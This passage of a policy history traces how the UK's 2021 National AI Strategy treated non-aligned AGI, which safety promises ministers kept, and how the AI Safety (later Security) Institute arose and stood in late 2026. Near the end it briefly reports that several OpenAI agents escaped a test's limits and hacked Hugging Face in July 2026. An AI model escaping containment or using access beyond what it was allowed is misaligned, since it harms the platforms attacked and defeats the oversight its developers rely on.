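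The ideas could also have travelled through personal connections. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to his biography in *Future Proof*. Graham's co-authors on the 2020 paper about verifiable claims included Leung, Anderljung and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Cambridge centre. The paper had nearly sixty authors, some of whom may hardly have known one another, but Graham had at least worked on the edge of the same research community.

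Most likely, the think tank and its academic allies supplied much of the content of the safety actions, and someone inside government who already cared about the subject got those actions into the text. Graham fits the role of that insider better than anyone else on record. The best test would be a draft of the passage from before June 2021. If it already contained the promises on monitoring and expertise, *Future Proof* could not have been their source.

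### Was it the first?

In February 2022, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer argued in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* that the government's resilience strategy should cover extreme risks. They wrote that in the National AI Strategy the government had affirmed "for the first time" that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. They knew the field well, but they were also trying to persuade ministers to go further, and crediting the government with a first was a good way to encourage it.

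Their own paper contains a partial counterexample. In July 2021, two months before the strategy, the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on national resilience. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said the government needed to follow the work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". So a minister had already publicly named AI as a possible threat to humanity, though she did not mention AGI or alignment and was describing something the government needed to learn about.

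The Integrated Review of March 2021, which set out the government's security and foreign policy, gave AI less attention than the strategy did. In it, ministers committed to preparing for unlikely events with catastrophic effects. Ord and colleagues, who were looking for this kind of material, welcomed that commitment but found the review "surprisingly light on AI". The 2022 paper also did not treat the government's 2018 reply to the House of Lords AI committee as a precedent. That reply dates from the same period as the AI Sector Deal, when ministers were mostly concerned with building an industry.

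This was probably the first British government strategy to name non-aligned AGI as a risk and promise to take it seriously. However, at least one person in government had spoken of AI as a danger to humanity before September 2021.

### Reactions in 2021

The warmest response came from people who already worked on the problem. In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh commended the government for "taking a leadership position" on the risks of a transformative technology. They also welcomed the attention to trustworthy AI and a diverse workforce, but found it "particularly pleasing" that ministers had recognised the need for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges. They did not use the term AGI, perhaps to keep the discussion broad or to avoid the science-fiction associations that had troubled the strategy's drafters.

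After praising the strategy, they wrote that the government had made important commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring progress, safety research and computing power for academics, and "must now back up these commitments" with money in the Spending Review. This was a generous reading of the strategy. On computing, for instance, it listed only a review of what the country needed. But the reading was useful to them, because a minister who accepts praise for a commitment finds it harder to deny having made one. They also offered their institutes' help. Five months later, in their paper with Mercer, they were still asking for better tracking of progress and more technical experts.

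The strategy also pleased supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had long counted AI among the main threats to humanity. Some were surprised by how well informed the document was. They quoted the AGI passages to one another and singled out the mention of catastrophic risks.

The UK Government's press release gave a different impression of the strategy, emphasising business use of AI, international investment, talent, a white paper on regulation and a new research programme. The University of Birmingham called the strategy "reassuringly familiar", which describes those themes much better than it describes the sentence on non-aligned AGI.

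The passage was also open to a long-standing objection from researchers on bias and surveillance. They argued that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts governments from the harm that existing systems do to people who are refused a job, a loan or a benefit. Part of the strategy supports their argument. The Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, which the government had set up, had recommended a mandatory duty on public bodies to be open about algorithms that significantly affect decisions about individuals. The government responded with research "with a view to developing" a standard. Ministers could thus sound responsible about superintelligence, without giving anything up, while putting off a binding rule on algorithms already in use.

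Defenders of the passage had two good replies. The first was that work on long-term safety overlaps with work on present harms. The safety research that Ord and colleagues wanted to fund included making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and finding out how they reach their outputs, which would also help someone challenging an unfair decision today. They also counted discrimination and mass unemployment among AI's risks. The second reply was that waiting is dangerous. Russell, whom Cummings quoted in *On the referendum #31*, compared confidence that AGI will never arrive to driving towards a cliff and trusting the car to run out of fuel first.

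The objection does not fit this strategy well as a complaint about priorities. The government gave AGI two short passages and no money, and wrote much more about standards, data and regulation for systems already in use. If ministers were slow to deal with algorithmic discrimination, their wish to keep regulation light explains that far better than any preoccupation with AGI.

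## What became of its commitments, and did they lead to the AI Safety Institute?

The government kept the strategy's best-known practical promises, though it was late on some. There is hardly any public evidence that it worked on the new safety promises before 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government set up the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

### The practical promises

Ministers reported on their progress in the UK government's AI Action Plan of 18 July 2022, ten months after the launch. That plan and later official statements give the following picture:

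| Promise in the strategy | What the government had done |
|---|---|
| Pilot an AI Standards Hub | Began the pilot in January 2022; full launch in October 2022 |
| Review the country's computing needs | Started the review by July 2022; report in March 2023 |
| Publish a white paper on regulation in early 2022 | Policy paper in July 2022; white paper in March 2023 |
| Publish a defence AI strategy | Done by July 2022 |
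| Consult on copyright and patents | Consulted and responded by July 2022 |
| Publish numerical indicators of progress | Still "developing appropriate metrics" in July 2022 |
| Set up horizon scanning for AI safety | Still looking for ways to do it in February 2023 |
| Assess long-term AI risks across government | No public trace by February 2023 |

The Hub exists to get more British organisations involved in writing technical standards, the agreed specifications for building, describing or testing a product. According to the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the Alan Turing Institute led the pilot with support from the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement. NPL's *Establishment of new AI Standards Hub pilot* describes the partners' plans for an online platform, practical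 tools for businesses and training materials. Liz Truss had replaced Johnson by the full launch, and Computer Weekly counted the Hub among the first initiatives her government publicly backed. DCMS and the Office for AI supported it at first. A later NPL page lists the same three partners, with the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in place of DCMS.

The computing review also led the government to set aside £900 million for a new supercomputer. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, welcomed the money in *A New National Purpose* (2023) but thought the plans far too small. By their reading of the review, the British state would have roughly as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to spread it over many uses.

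The white paper was about a year late, partly because of political upheaval. Johnson resigned in the summer of 2022, and Truss was prime minister for only 49 days. In the Action Plan, ministers had postponed the white paper until the end of 2022, but Sunak's government did not publish it until March 2023.

The Action Plan does not report on the Turing Institute's guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, which Philp had promised to update. Ministers meant the plan as a showcase, so the omission is only weak evidence that the work had stalled. In April 2022, while officials were still preparing the plan, AI Council members asked whether it could describe progress on the strategy's actions in more detail (AI Council minutes, 2022).

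### The safety promises

The Action Plan contains nothing on AGI, horizon scanning or long-term risk from AI. Ministers reported progress on nothing in the strategy's passage on safety except the plans for defence and foreign investment, which predated the strategy. The nearest thing to new safety research was an £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation.

In September 2022 the deputy head of the Office for AI updated the AI Council on the strategy's delivery and asked for members' priorities, but the Council's record (AI Council, 2022) contains nothing about long-term risk.

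In February 2023, an MP asked what assessment the government had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". Paul Scully, then a technology minister, replied for DSIT in *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023). He cited no assessment, but pointed to the coming white paper, the AI Standards Hub and the £8.5 million programme. He also said that the government would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning". Seventeen months earlier, it had promised to set up horizon scanning within a year.

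There is no public evidence of the horizon-scanning function or the cross-government assessment in the first year and a half. Officials may have done some of this work in secret, especially with the security agencies. But if Scully knew of an assessment, he had good reason to mention it and could have done so without revealing its contents.

Blair and Hague's report gives another reason to doubt that anyone was scanning the horizon effectively. They wrote that the government's advisory channels did not notice the transformer, the design behind modern language models, or its use in those models until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

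By February 2024 the government had something like what it had promised. Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that ten officials worked in a central AI risk function, which kept a register of AI risks. The UK government also published five scenarios for AI in 2030. The document discussed whether and when AGI might arrive, but argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it counts as AGI. However, this work came after ChatGPT, and the risk register was part of the government's plans for regulation.

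### James Phillips

James Phillips, Johnson's former science adviser, was harsher about the government's record. He said in 2023 that "nothing has been done for the last three to four years", a period that includes the strategy and much of his own time in Downing Street.

Phillips's account of those years is the best evidence that people around Johnson worried about advanced AI. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, he recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and grew "increasingly concerned". He wrote that researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence (AI more capable than people) than anyone was saying in public, and that some were frightened by what they were building. He published this in October 2023, while arguing for stronger action, and may have remembered the alarm as clearer than it was. But his account fits the view that the AGI passage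 came from inside Downing Street, and it suggests that concern there did not lead to a budget or a team.

Johnson had raised the subject in 2019, when he asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". His remarks did not immediately lead to any policy, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

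### From white paper to taskforce

The March 2023 white paper kept to the strategy's economic approach. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote of making Britain an "AI superpower", and the government proposed to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators. The government acknowledged that foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, might not fit this arrangement, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them. According to the AI Council (2023), officials were still asking it in April how horizon scanning should work.

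The government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce the same month, with an initial £100 million. At first it was largely an industrial project. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers wanted Britain to have its own capabilities in foundation models and to use "safe and reliable" ones widely. The taskforce's first head was a civil servant, DSIT's Head of Digital Regulation.

Its purpose changed within about two months. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three had met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.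 Hayward (2023) reported in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that by mid-June the government was telling journalists it would take a harder line.

Sunak announced the summit in June and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written of the race to build AGI, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". The government would probably not have chosen him if it had wanted only to spread the use of AI.

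The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. By September it had an advisory board of AI researchers and national security specialists and was recruiting its own researchers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). At the strategy's launch, Philp had used "safety" to refer to guidance for public bodies, but officials now told the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that, for the taskforce and the summit, the word meant long-term risks from frontier AI.

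### The end of the AI Council and the Office for AI

Blair and Hague published their report on 13 June 2023. Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote it for them, and the introduction to Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023), in *We need to be terrified for our lives*, names Phillips as the lead author. They argued that most people who understood the newest AI worked in companies, while the government was listening to senior academics from fields that had fallen behind. They therefore wanted ministers to:

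- dissolve the AI Council and get more advice from leading technology companies
- have the head of the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister
- give the taskforce more than £100 million, which was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget
- create a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test advanced models and work out how to control them

They also wrote that the UK government's AI strategy made "little to no mention of AGI, LLMs or similar issues" (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT). This is an understatement, because the strategy has two passages on AGI. But Phillips had worked in Johnson's Downing Street, and if he thought so little of those passages, they can't have had much influence on the people pressing for change in 2023.

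The Council met for the last time on 21 June, eight days after the report came out. The report probably had little to do with this, since members' terms were running out and the government had already promised in its March white paper to review the Council's role. In its notice of 7 July, the government said that a wider group of expert advisers would replace the Council and work alongside the taskforce. It also credited the Council's members with a key role in the National AI Strategy.

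Members had disagreed about long-term risk. Marc Warner told the BBC that some powerful AGI systems might eventually have to be banned (*Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*). Neil Lawrence wrote to Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, on 6 June to support the white paper and warn her against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). At the last meeting, officials asked members where Britain should focus its AI safety research. The members suggested bringing disciplines together, improving public understanding and influencing AI systems "before they are ready and released to the market", according to the minutes (AI Council, 2023).

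In September, the government closed a second source of advice by disbanding the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation without a public announcement, The Record reported. Wendy Hall, one of the people who had done most to bring about the strategy, later told a House of Lords committee, "I cannot tell you if there is a functioning AI strategy". By then, two years after the launch, she no longer had an official role or received updates, according to Computer Weekly's *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety*.

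Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 and moved responsibility for AI there, so the Office for AI no longer had to coordinate two departments. It was still running the Council's secretariat that June, but DSIT later absorbed the Office into its ordinary AI policy staff.

### Bletchley Park and the institute

A week before the summit, Sunak said that companies were the only ones testing the most advanced models and that the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said he would not rush to regulate. James Heale of The Spectator thought the speech was very different from Johnson's boosterism.

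At the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its purpose was to test advanced systems "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

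Two advisers did much of the work. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led on both the summit and the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*. Matt Clifford, who ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. On 8 November, Clifford gave evidence to a House of Commons committee chaired by Greg Clark, who had helped to commission the Hall–Pesenti review in 2017.

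### A continuation or a fresh start?

The strategy and the institute are linked. "Minimising surprise" is close to what the government had meant by horizon scanning, and the institute's testing is a much more ambitious form of the monitoring it had promised. Some of the same people are also connected to both. Jade Leung contributed to *Future Proof*, the 2021 report that recommended including long-term risk in the strategy, and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had sat on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the science agency that Graham says he established. Stuart Russell and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worried about AGI long before ChatGPT, both signed the pause letter.

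Most of these links are between people who cared about the same problem and do not depend on the strategy. Leung would have been an obvious recruit for any government that wanted to test advanced AI. De Zoete's seat on the board does not connect him with the strategy either. The computing review is a firmer link, because it was promised in the strategy and Blair and Hague treated it as a first step towards a serious national effort. But the review was meant to give British researchers and companies enough computing power, and the taskforce had its own budget.

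The case that the institute was a fresh start is stronger than the case that it grew out of the strategy. The taskforce began with new money and an industrial purpose, and turned to safety only after a burst of public warnings and Sunak's meetings with the heads of the leading companies. Its leader came from outside government. The summit also had an older source than the strategy, since in 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI.

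Ritchie and colleagues also attribute the institute's creation mainly to ChatGPT and the alarm that followed. They mention the strategy's safety section as a proposal for future work but do not trace the institute to it. Ritchie's co-author Markus Anderljung had contributed to *Future Proof*, so he had more reason than most to see a connection.

The government would therefore very probably have created the institute even if the strategy had never mentioned AGI. The passage may have made it easier for officials to raise the subject, but they had built nothing on it that Sunak could expand.

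### The institute in late 2026

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

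The institute's job is to gather evidence on AI risks with serious security implications, such as systems that help people make chemical and biological weapons or that escape human control. In January 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government had said much the same in 2021, but by 2026 the institute was testing models, supporting a £15 million fund for alignment research and sharing its findings with national security bodies, as a minister told the Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

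The institute still depends on companies to let it test their models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised it for working as fast as a start-up once his company had given it access. Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but a year later it had not acted, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected to Clifford's plan to stay on as chair of ARIA while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October ministers were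 still struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.
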